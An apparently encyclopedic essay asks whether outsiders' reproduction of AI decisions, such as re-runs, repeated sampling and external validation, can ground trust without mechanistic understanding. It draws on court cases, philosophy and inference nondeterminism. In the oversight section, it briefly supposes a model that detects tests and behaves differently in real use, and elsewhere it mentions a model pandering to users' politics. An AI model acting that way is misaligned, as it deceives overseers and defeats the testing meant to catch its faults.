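# Reproducibility by outsiders as a standard for trusting AI decision systems

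## What it means for an outsider to reproduce a decision

Reproducibility by outsiders is a proposed standard for deciding when to trust an AI decision system. Such a system is software, together with its data, settings and instructions, whose output decides or strongly shapes what happens to someone. Supporters of the standard hold that people can rely on a system if outsiders can reproduce its decisions, even when nobody understands how it works inside. An outsider is a person or body that neither built nor operates the system and does not depend on its builders or operators. The rival view is that oversight needs mechanistic understanding, meaning knowledge of the internal computation that leads a model from an input to an output.

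Suppose a benefits office refuses a claim for unemployment benefit on a language model's recommendation. An official signed the refusal, but the claimant thinks it is wrong, and the claimant's adviser wants to check it.

The case is invented, but Nevada has something close to it. The state's employment department (DETR) worked with Google on an assistant for appeals against unemployment benefit decisions. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the assistant compares the hearing transcript with relevant cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision to a human referee. DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025) says the referee keeps full authority over the outcome. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that in tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes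 cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents; the department's director said the department had fixed both faults. The department does not need claimants' consent to put their appeals through the system.

### What the adviser would need

The most literal check is an exact re-run: running the same system on the same input and seeing whether the output is identical. For that the adviser needs:

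- the input, meaning the claim, the transcript and whatever else the office submitted, word for word;
- the retrieved documents, such as statutes and earlier rulings, that the software looked up and placed before the model;
- the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before the user's text and that the user usually never sees;
- the exact version of the model;
- the sampling settings, and the seed, a number that fixes the random choices the software makes while generating text;
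- the serving software and hardware that ran the model.

The claimant probably holds most of the input and nothing else. The documents that the software retrieved for the model are easy to overlook. If the office's software missed a medical certificate and the adviser supplies the complete file, the model may well give a different answer. That result is useful, but the adviser has not re-run the original decision, because the model received different input. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) advise operators to log the full text that the software assembled for the model, along with every tool result, retry and intermediate step, because the final answer alone often doesn't show where two runs began to differ.

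Recording the model version does not guarantee that the version still exists. OpenAI, for example, gives users a "system fingerprint" that describes the configuration behind an answer. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out that users can detect a change from the fingerprint but cannot use it to restore the earlier configuration.

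### How a language model produces text

The reason for the longer items on that list lies in how the text comes about. A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Training sets the model's weights, the learned numbers that, with the architecture, define the model. At each step the model takes all the tokens so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A formula named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

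p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even as it increases.

Hydari and Iqbal work through a toy customer-service assistant with only four possible next tokens, which the model scores as follows: look up the order (2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask for clarification (1.0), and deny the request (−1.0). They vary only the temperature.

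| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Changing one setting, which the customer never sees, raises the chance of a denial from about one in a thousand to about one in thirteen.

The software can take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding), which people usually request by setting the temperature to zero. More often it samples, by drawing a number between 0 and 1. If the four probabilities for temperature 1 are laid end to end across that range, denial takes up the last stretch, from about 0.981 upwards, so a draw of 0.985 produces a denial. The number comes from a pseudo-random generator, a deterministic program that starts from a seed, so the same seed gives 0.985 again and the same denial.

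The software then adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the step. Small differences grow because once one token differs, every later score is computed from a different text. Exact re-runs are still possible in principle. Two copies with the same weights, text and generator state compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and pick the same token. They therefore begin the next step in identical states, and this continues to the end. This assumes that equal inputs give exactly equal scores, which may not be true on a busy commercial service, partly because the computer handles each request alongside a changing set of others.

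### Three kinds of reproduction

If an exact re-run succeeds, the adviser learns that the system does produce this refusal from this file and these settings, as the office said, and that nobody altered the advice afterwards. This is useful in an appeal, but it doesn't show whether the refusal was typical. Re-running the model with the seed the office provides will return the same answer every time, even if the model gives that answer in only one of fifty runs when the seed varies.

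Statistical reproduction deals with that gap. The adviser runs the system many times and checks whether the outputs follow the expected distribution. If 195 of 200 runs refuse the claim, the refusal reflects how the system treats this file. If only four do, the claimant was unlucky and has a grievance even though the operator followed every procedure. Too few runs can miss a rare refusal. If the refusal had the 1.9% probability of the toy example, ten runs would show no refusal about 82% of the time, and the adviser would need around 155 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

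Researchers already test models by repeating the same decision. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two homeless households should get scarce transitional housing, and they asked each model each question ten times. They also had models rank real households using assessments made in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. The rankings were extremely inconsistent between runs and between models. To keep the real records confidential, the researchers processed them only with models that ran on local machines. An adviser holding a claimant's medical history would face the same constraint.

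Neither method shows that a refusal is correct, because a system can cite the wrong statute every time. To check correctness, the adviser needs external validation, which is a test on new cases that outsiders choose and whose right answers are known. Nevada's tests come close to this, but the state judged the results itself. Its contract with Google required a 90% success rate, and according to The Nevada Independent, a decision counted as a success if state workers judged it correct. Even if 90% of rulings really were correct, one in ten would be wrong, and a claimant could not tell from the rate whether their own ruling was among them.

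It can also be hard to establish the right answer. Pokharel and colleagues compared the models with the official scores that rank households by vulnerability, and with caseworkers' actual decisions. The official scores did not predict the caseworkers' decisions well, and the models did worse. When two human standards disagree, someone has to choose which counts as correct before validation can start.

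Reproducing a system's performance does not necessarily confirm the claims made about it. *From Model Performance to Claim* (Kou, 2024) distinguishes the two. In one of its invented cases, a misinformation detector scores 85% on a second test, below the 95% its makers reported, but still cuts the workload of human moderators as they had said it would. The reverse case, in which the performance is reproduced but the claim remains untested, matters more here. Nevada DETR states that its assistant has "significantly improved" consistency and equity across cases. An outsider could reproduce the 90% figure exactly and still have no evidence about whether that is true.

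### The standard terms

Scientists do not agree on the words for these distinctions. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) calls a result "reproduced" when a different team gets it with the original team's materials and set-up, and "replicated" when a different team gets it with its own materials. Until 2020 ACM used the two words the other way round (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020), so papers from around that time can mislead. For example, *Improving Accountability in Recommender Systems Research Through Reproducibility* (Bellogín and Said, 2021) uses the old definitions. It also defines a third term, repeatability, as the same team getting the same result with the same set-up.

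Metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility a little differently. JCGM's *2.20 repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the field's international vocabulary, defines repeatability conditions as those that keep the procedure, operators, instrument and place the same over a short time. Reproducibility conditions vary the places, operators and instruments. JCGM adds that a specification should list, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not, which is good advice for audits of AI systems too. JCGM's *2.25 measurement reproducibility* defines reproducibility as a kind of precision, meaning how closely results agree. Results can agree closely and still be wrong, as when a badly calibrated scale gives the same wrong weight every time.

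Under the ACM's current terms, an office tests repeatability when it re-runs its own decision, and an adviser tests reproducibility when re-running that decision with the office's materials. Statistical reproduction also counts as reproducibility, since the ACM asks for agreement "with stated precision" over several trials and does not require identical output. External validation does not properly fit any of the ACM's terms, because the system stays the same while the cases change. It is closer to reproducibility as defined in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), where the same model gives similar findings when applied to new data. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found that repeating a study on a commercial model fits neither ACM definition, partly because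 the model may have changed in the meantime.

*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) argues that requiring bit-identical output is a holdover from an older kind of computing and makes little sense for models that run on graphics processors, where two runs give almost identical results. That seems right for an economist who classifies thousands of documents, since a few changed labels barely affect the total. But a claimant has only one decision, and if approval and refusal were nearly tied, a tiny deviation could change the outcome.

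### Understanding a decision and explaining it afterwards

A refusal letter usually gives reasons, and a language model can write them fluently. The model generates these reasons token by token, as it does the refusal, so an exact re-run would reproduce both without making the reasons more credible. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that language models' justifications for their decisions tend not to be faithful to the reasoning that produced them. The letter may give the reason that the claimant left a job without good cause when the decision depended on something else in the file.

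Mechanistic understanding would show what a system's output depended on. More importantly, it could help outsiders assess behaviour on inputs they have not tested. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows nearly 10^94 different texts of twenty tokens, so outsiders can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues argue that knowledge of the internal computation could help researchers predict behaviour across broad classes of inputs and could provide evidence that a fault is absent, whereas queries can only show that one is present. In their example, a model might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether a user had presented as conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any collection of answers that showed no pandering. They also concede that, as of 2024, such detailed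 understanding was not yet possible for the most advanced models.

### What outsiders may see

How much an outsider can do depends on access. Black-box access only lets them send inputs and see outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the weights, the internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes to reach an answer) and the gradients, which show how small changes would alter the result. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data, logs and staff. Casper and colleagues hold that serious audits need both white-box and outside-the-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum, arguing that it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit and poses fewer risks than stronger forms of access.

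The access an adviser needs does not always follow the order of this ladder. Statistical reproduction and external validation need only black-box access, as long as the queries reach the system the office actually uses, including its system prompt and document search. An exact re-run needs logs and settings, which are outside-the-box material. Someone must also run the original weights, but the adviser doesn't need to see them. Mechanistic understanding needs white-box access and a great deal of expertise.

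### What oversight is for

Whether reproduction can replace understanding depends on the overseer's aim. If the aim is to catch errors, reproduction is probably enough, at least for the kinds of error the testers thought to include, because outside testers can count wrongful refusals even if no one knows how they arise.

A claimant contesting a decision, however, cares about one case rather than a rate. Evidence that the same file usually leads to approval, or that it does so once the missing certificate is restored, might be enough to win an appeal. It might not be enough if the tribunal wants to know why the claim failed.

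An overseer may also want to predict what the system will do in new cases, such as after a change in the law or for a claimant with an unusual work history. Past results support such predictions only to the extent that the new cases resemble the old ones, and it is hard to know which similarities matter without understanding how the system makes decisions.

The hardest aim is to detect deception. If a model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in each, outsiders could re-run their tests repeatedly and get the same reassuring result.

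## Reasons to ask for reproduction instead of an explanation

Courts have asked for reproduction mainly because people cannot properly contest a decision that they cannot check. Some philosophers argue that a good record of results can justify relying on a system that nobody understands. Their argument needs evidence about many decisions, whereas the legal one is about recalculating a single decision. Both arguments leave out some of what people want from an explanation.

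### Houston's teacher scores

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston Independent School District rated its teachers partly by their EVAAS (Educational Value-Added Assessment System) scores, which a private company, SAS, calculated. Nine teachers and their union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether a public employer may dismiss people based on a secret algorithm.

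EVAAS compares the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The score then becomes an index:

Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score / standard error

The standard error measures the statistical uncertainty of the score. An index between −1 and 1 meant no detectable difference from average growth. A teacher below −1 got the rating "below", and a teacher below −2 got "well below".

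The district used these ratings in deciding which teachers to keep. Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and 30% the year after. In 2012 the district made low value-added growth a reason for not renewing a contract, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective on their scores. About a fifth of the teachers it rated ineffective left in the 2011–12 school year, and about a quarter left in each of the next two years. The district maintained that it never dismissed anyone on the score alone, but Judge Stephen Smith found that the record indicated otherwise.

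SAS treated its algorithms and source code as trade secrets and withheld them from both the teachers and the district. The district did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so. It conceded that teachers could not replicate their own scores from the information they had. The union's expert could not replicate them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher would get.

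The district admitted that mistakes could still happen, for example through mistyped data or faulty code, but it told teachers that it could not recalculate one score on its own. Changing one teacher's data meant paying SAS to re-run the analysis for the whole district, which might alter everyone else's results. Smith concluded that a teacher would need the data behind every score to verify one.

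The teachers relied on an earlier case about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. The samples no longer existed when the controllers wanted to test them. An appeals court held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure, entitled them to run their own tests, and that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. Smith thought the same principle applied to the teachers.

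The district replied that the Constitution does not require anyone to replicate a score "down to the last decimal point". Smith answered that SAS calculated the scores to two decimal places, so an error of a hundredth could change a teacher's rating. The union's expert pointed out that −1.99 and −2.01 fall into different categories although the difference means nothing. The index is measured in standard errors, so that gap is a fiftieth of one, far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurement. Smith's answer seems right as long as the district uses a sharp cut-off, but the example suggests that a perfectly reproduced score may deserve very little weight.

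Only the teachers' claim about verifying their scores survived in court. In considering it, Smith defined accuracy narrowly, as correct calculation by the vendor's own method from the right data. He considered separately whether EVAAS identified good teachers, and the teachers lost on that question because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" as long as they are rational. They also lost the claim closest to a demand for an explanation, that the system was too vague to show them how to earn a higher rating.

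Even that claim never reached a final judgment. Smith had only refused to decide it in the district's favour without a trial, and the two sides settled five months later. Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as a basis for termination. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

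Smith did not think the teachers could force SAS to publish its secrets. He wrote that if an agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy while leaving the secrets protected. That forces a choice between secrecy and verification, though newer techniques such as cryptographic commitments may make the choice less stark.

### Dutch nitrogen permits

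In the Netherlands, outsiders could run the AERIUS software but still could not check the decisions made with it. From July 2015, Dutch authorities had to use AERIUS to judge how much nitrogen a farm, road or housing project would deposit on protected nature areas. Users entered the sources of emissions, and the program calculated the deposit at fixed points. Projects that deposited less than 0.05 moles of nitrogen per hectare per year generally needed no permission, those that deposited up to 1 mole generally needed only a notification, and those above that needed a permit. By the end of 2016, the scheme had produced 3,103 notifications and 4,299 permit applications.

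The software and 190 fact sheets about its methods and data were on a public website. On 17 May 2017, the country's highest general administrative court, the Council of State (Raad van State), nevertheless warned that the scheme could be a "black box" to people who wanted to challenge a permit. In *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2*, it held that the responsible ministers had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the scheme in full, in good time and without being asked. Opponents could then contest them with reasons, and judges could review the result.

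Benhadi (2019), in *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht*, lists ten of the gaps the court found. For instance, the calculations behind the 0.05 threshold were missing, and it was unclear how the ministers had estimated the share of farms that would close. It was also unclear how the forecasts accounted for ammonia levels in the air, which had not fallen for a long time. An environmental group had told the court that calculated emissions fell between 2000 and 2012 while the measured concentration did not. Running AERIUS again would have returned the same forecast and revealed nothing about that conflict.

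The Dutch public health and environment institute, RIVM, examined AERIUS and found that it processed emissions and modelled deposits correctly. It also found no stated grounds for several policy decisions to use higher emission figures in AERIUS than in other areas of policy. RIVM's own analyses went into the nitrogen scheme, so it was not strictly an outsider. Still, its findings show that a calculation can pass a technical check while some of the choices behind it remain unexplained.

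Reproducibility had already served as a legal test in two Dutch cases about noise. In the 2015 case, which Benhadi describes, residents challenged plans for a ring road in Groningen. The minister admitted that an expert could not check or reproduce the noise study from the published maps and data, because they lacked the coordinates of the computer model. He argued that the files were too large to attach, and that an expert could have made an appointment to look at them. The court rejected this, saying that if the data are too large for an annex, the authority should provide them digitally, and if even that is impossible, it should at least state where people can inspect them. A decision on noise limits failed for a similar reason in 2016.

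The duty has since narrowed. Verboeket and van den Brink (2026) write in *Netherlands* that it applies particularly to data that someone enters for the case at hand. An authority must release the standard data, which are the same for every case, only if an affected party needs them for an appeal, and that party should specify which data it wants where possible. This keeps the burden on authorities manageable, but an affected party may struggle to specify data it has never seen. It is also unclear whether a language model's weights would count as standard data, since they are the same for every case but shape every answer.

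The rulings on AERIUS and noise concerned models that experts had written down. In Tilburg University's *Algorithmic government*, the legal scholar Jurgen Goossens raises a further difficulty for officials who use a system that learns. A court looks back at the moment of the decision, so it needs the rule and the data exactly as they were then. If the system keeps changing, someone has to store every version.

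### An Austrian credit score

A reproducible calculation may still be incomprehensible to the person it concerns. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law (the GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer asked for it.

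The dispute reached an administrative court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give the customer. The expert wanted the company to disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave to each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With this information, she could have recalculated her score and compared it with other people's.

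The Vienna court had good reason to demand so much, because the information the company gave the customer suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the actual assessment had led to a refusal. The court reasoned that if nobody can verify an explanation, a company can give a false one, which makes the right to an explanation useless.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that people need to understand why an automated decision was made in order to contest it. The company must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied". Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because an ordinary person could not follow them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to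 a different result.

Someone who can reproduce a decision can also find out what the system would have decided with different data. They can change one item, such as the customer's address, and run the system again without looking inside the model. For a formula, one run with each version is enough, but a language model that samples its output needs many.

The judgment deals less well with the Vienna court's worry about false explanations. It requires the company to explain the discrepancy between the two results. If the company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally override the customer's right of access. But the authority or court has to balance interests, and the judgment does not expressly require either to recalculate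 the score.

The Texas and Luxembourg rulings are easier to reconcile than they seem. The Houston teachers had a union and an expert who could have used the code, but the GDPR right belongs to an individual, who may have neither. Someone without that help needs an explanation to decide whether to complain, and needs somebody else to test whether the explanation is true.

### Logs and explanations in the EU AI Act

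The EU's AI Act contains a right to an explanation and a logging duty that could help with reproduction. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, so these rules would probably cover a benefits office like the one in the invented case.

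The logs are meant to help identify risks and monitor how a system performs. For most systems, Article 12 does not specify what each entry must contain or require enough detail to repeat a decision. An operator might comply without recording the seed or the full text given to the model. Authorities can request the logs, but the Act gives the claimant no direct right to them. Keeping logs for six months may also be too little if an appeal takes longer.

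Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that people consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR provision in the Austrian case, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can also apply where an official signs what the system recommends.

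The logging duty does not apply yet. An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). According to Leaseurope (2026), a leasing industry federation, the high-risk requirements will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028. These requirements were originally due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026. Stand-alone systems include those for employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

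The start date for the right to explanation is less clear. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the logging duty, and it was also originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the amendment postpones the rules for those systems. Lawyers may well disagree about whether people can use the right before December 2027.

### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

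The court cases explain why someone might need to check a decision. They don't explain why a successful check should satisfy people who still have no idea how the system works. For that, supporters of reproduction often turn to medicine. The philosopher Alex London set out the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), and his argument runs roughly as follows:

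1. Doctors reasonably use treatments whose mechanism nobody knows, provided there is good evidence that they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain its effect, and the way lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain.
2. Theories about mechanisms in medicine are often incomplete or wrong, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a treatment works.
3. Patients are therefore better off if regulators demand evidence of accuracy for a defined use, instead of preferring an explainable system that is less accurate.

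Heart medicine offers an example of the second step. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of a higher risk of death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress them. This plausible mechanism misled doctors into expecting the drugs to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients who took one of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

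The comparison with drug trials supports external validation much more than it supports re-running. A trial tests a drug on new patients and records what happens to them. Regulators wouldn't approve a drug just because a second factory could make identical tablets, but they do check that the tablets on sale match the compound in the trial. An exact re-run can do a similar job for software by linking a particular decision to the system that outsiders tested.

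The comparison with drug approval may be limited, however. A compound stays the same after approval, whereas an operator can change a model or its instructions overnight. Drug trials can also count deaths, which nobody disputes. Decisions about benefits or housing often lack such an outcome, and a long record of tests does not help much if the testers cannot agree on which answers are right.

### Reliability as a ground for belief

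Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a more general version of the argument, which they call computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). It builds on a theory of knowledge, due mainly to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can justifiably believe that there is a tree outside without knowing anything about the retina.

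Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations. If a person believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it, the belief is justified, even if no human could follow all the steps. They then ask how anyone can tell that a simulation is reliable, and they give four sources of evidence:

- verification and validation, meaning checks that the program solves its equations properly and that its results fit the world;
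- robustness analysis, which looks at whether a result holds up across different models or assumptions;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge.

Durán and Karin Jongsma extended the idea to medical AI in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). They doubt that transparency can achieve what people expect of it. If a second algorithm explains the first, for example, users need a reason to trust the second one too. At some point they have to rely on evidence that a method works.

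This is a serious argument, and it probably describes how people already use most complicated instruments. But reproducibility isn't sufficient for trust, because a system can repeat the same mistake every time. The list of evidence also includes verification, which normally requires someone to examine the code, so outsiders can't get all of that evidence from queries.

Reliability also depends on which cases one counts. Suppose outsiders test a benefits system on 1,000 claims. It gets 96% right among 950 claimants with ordinary work histories, and 60% right among 50 seasonal workers. The overall rate is 94.2%, which would badly mislead a seasonal worker who relied on it. The testers can report the groups separately if they think of it, but a person belongs to many groups, and past results alone do not show which ones matter. Some understanding of how the system reaches its answers would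 help testers choose them.

Durán and Jongsma themselves limit the theory. They hold that a reliable result can justify a doctor's belief but is not enough to justify acting on it. For example, a model may correctly predict that a treatment will extend a patient's life, but the patient may still prefer not to have it.

### Forensic examiners as black boxes

Forensic science provides a precedent for judging a decision-maker by results. Fingerprint examiners rely on trained judgement to compare a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's print, and they cannot fully describe how they reach a conclusion. In 2016 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology argued that courts should want evidence from "black-box studies" of such methods, which treat the examiner's reasoning as unknown. Researchers give many examiners pairs of samples whose origin the researchers know, and count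 the errors.

The best-known study of fingerprints is *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (2011), by Bradford Ulery and colleagues. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons of prints from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same person. About seven months later, the researchers retested 72 of the examiners on 25 of their earlier pairs. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive", and the changes occurred mainly on difficult pairs.

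These studies include versions of both external validation and statistical reproduction, and they show why both are useful. The error rates measure how often examiners are wrong, and the repeat test identifies the kinds of comparison where a conclusion depends partly on chance. A court could ask for the same figures about a language model, and they would be cheaper to get because the test can be run on a model thousands of times.

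The precedent is a weaker argument for re-running the same system. In the 2011 study, no two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner looking at the same pair would have caught every one. Two copies of a model with the same weights, input and settings will usually make all the same mistakes. A different system, or a person who has not seen the first answer, is closer to a second examiner.

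The fingerprint examiners were volunteers who knew they were being studied, so they may have been more careful than usual. A court can also cross-examine an examiner about a particular print. Black-box studies supply a background error rate for that questioning but do not replace it.

### When explanations improve the results

All these arguments rely on judging a system by its outcomes. A 2026 paper in *Minds and Machines* accepts that standard but argues that it gives people a reason to want explanations, which help them correct a system's errors.

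Testing the software alone can understate how much explanations help when a person reviews the system's advice, as the referees do in Nevada. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. With explanations, the referees catch 60 of the 100 errors and wrongly overturn 20 correct recommendations, so the office gets 940 cases right. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is realistic. The Nevada tool sometimes cited the wrong law, and a referee can notice this only if the citation is visible.

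Explanations can also make decisions less accurate. If fluent explanations persuade the referees to accept bad advice, the referees might catch only 10 errors while still overturning 20 correct recommendations. The office would then get 890 cases right, fewer than the software alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Gagan Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

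The objection is a good one. It shows that outsiders should test the whole arrangement, including the official and whatever the official sees on the screen, but it does not establish that explanations always help. Reliabilists could accept this quite easily, since an official working with a system is also a process with an error rate. But they cannot treat explanations as irrelevant before anyone has run the test.

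### Decisions that need a justification

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) raise a different objection. They argue that a decision needs a justification, which neither reproducing the decision nor understanding its mechanism provides.

In the case of the refused benefit claim, a re-run shows that the system produces the refusal from the claimant's file. A complete account of the model's internal computation would show which parts of the file caused the refusal. The claimant can accept both and still ask why those facts should disqualify anyone. To answer, the office has to point to a rule, show that the facts satisfy it, and defend its reading of the rule if someone objects. Similarly, a full description of what happened in a judge's brain would not show whether the judgment was sound.

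This helps explain the Dutch ruling, in which the court wanted the grounds for the ministers' choices even though anyone could run the software. It also suggests that an office could justify a decision without understanding the model. An official could read the file, find that the law requires a refusal, and write the reasons independently. If those reasons are correct, how the model arrived at the same answer may not matter much.

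The real cause of a decision matters when it is something the law forbids. Suppose a model refuses a claim because of the claimant's foreign surname and would otherwise have approved it. An official could still write a letter that justifies the refusal on the valid ground that the claimant left a job, which would hide the unequal treatment. To detect this, outsiders need to find out what the output depended on, either by re-running the file with another surname or by examining the model's internals. For similar reasons, a court in The Hague ruled in 2020 against SyRI, a Dutch system for predicting benefit fraud. According to Tilburg University, the government gave so little insight into the risk model that citizens could not check whether it discriminated.

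In some settings, a low error rate is nearly enough to justify using a model. A hospital that uses one to choose which scans a radiologist reads first can defend the practice by showing that it finds more cancers in time. The patients have no competing legal claims that depend on the model's reasons. Benefit decisions are different because the law determines who is entitled to what. A claimant who meets the conditions should be paid, even if the office decides almost every other case correctly.

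### The purposes that survive

The case for reproduction is strongest when the dispute is about whether an office calculated a decision as it claims, and none of the philosophical objections affects this use. The Houston teachers needed only reproduction for their claim about procedure. A theory of how students learn would not have helped them check whether SAS had used the right data.

The argument for using outside tests to estimate error rates also still holds, provided the tests use new cases with answers that people can agree on and include the officials who act on the output. Regulators could reasonably use the results to decide whether an office may use a system, or which of two systems it should buy.

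Reproduction can give a person contesting a decision evidence, but it cannot settle the matter. It can show that the outcome was a fluke or that it changes with the claimant's surname, and either finding could be decisive. If the refusal is stable and unaffected by anything improper, the office still has to explain why the law supports it, and the claimant should be able to respond.

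## Why the same model can answer the same question differently

An adviser who re-runs a refused claim may get an approval even though the office has changed neither the model nor the file. One reason is that the software is usually designed to draw each token at random, so a different seed can produce a different answer. The other is that computers round numbers as they calculate, and a busy server does not always round them the same way. This unintended variation can slightly shift the model's scores before the software draws a token.

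A seed controls only the random draws, and on a shared server it may not control even those, because the usual sampling function can give a request different random numbers depending on which other requests run alongside it. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, now accepts a separate seed for each request. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, the same input and seed then always give the same result at any temperature, as long as SGLang also runs in a mode that keeps the rounding consistent.

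Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws altogether. Many people expect identical answers from then on, but rounding can still change them.

### How the order of addition changes a sum

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. In FP16, a common 16-bit format, it can store only whole numbers between 1,024 and 2,048. Zhang (2025), in *Notes & Learnings*, uses this format to add 1,230, 23.4 and 23.4, which should come to 1,276.8:

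- Adding from left to right, 1,230 + 23.4 = 1,253.4, which rounds to 1,253. Then 1,253 + 23.4 = 1,276.4, which rounds to 1,276.
- Adding the two small numbers first gives 46.8. Then 1,230 + 46.8 = 1,276.8, which rounds to 1,277.

Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that is coarser than the 32-bit format FP32. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 0.0016 + 0.0027 + 1. The next number after 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, they make 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1 separately, each one rounds away and the total stays at 1. Both results follow the rules of the format, so neither is a malfunction. FP32 gives the same result in both orders here, although it has rounding errors in other sums.

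### From a busy server to a different answer

Language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many additions at once. A common explanation for varying answers was that the parallel parts finish in an unpredictable order. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered a different explanation on Thinking Machines' *Connectionism*, the company's research blog. Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quotes their main point, which is that the load on the server keeps changing. The effect reaches the answer in five steps:

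1. The server processes several users' requests together as a batch, because this is faster. The size of the batch depends on how many people are using the service at that moment.
2. The batch size affects the order of addition. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CORUN*, illustrate this with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone, the GPU splits it between two processing units and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four rows, each unit has enough to do, so one unit adds up the whole row as ((a + b) + c) + d.
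3. The new order changes the rounding, and the logits shift slightly.
4. If two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can reverse their ranking. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.
5. The model computes every later token from a different text, so the answers diverge.

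Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time, then ran them again on a server that received six requests per second. The two answers to each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched for all 512. But after the first difference, most pairs shared almost no further stretch of text.

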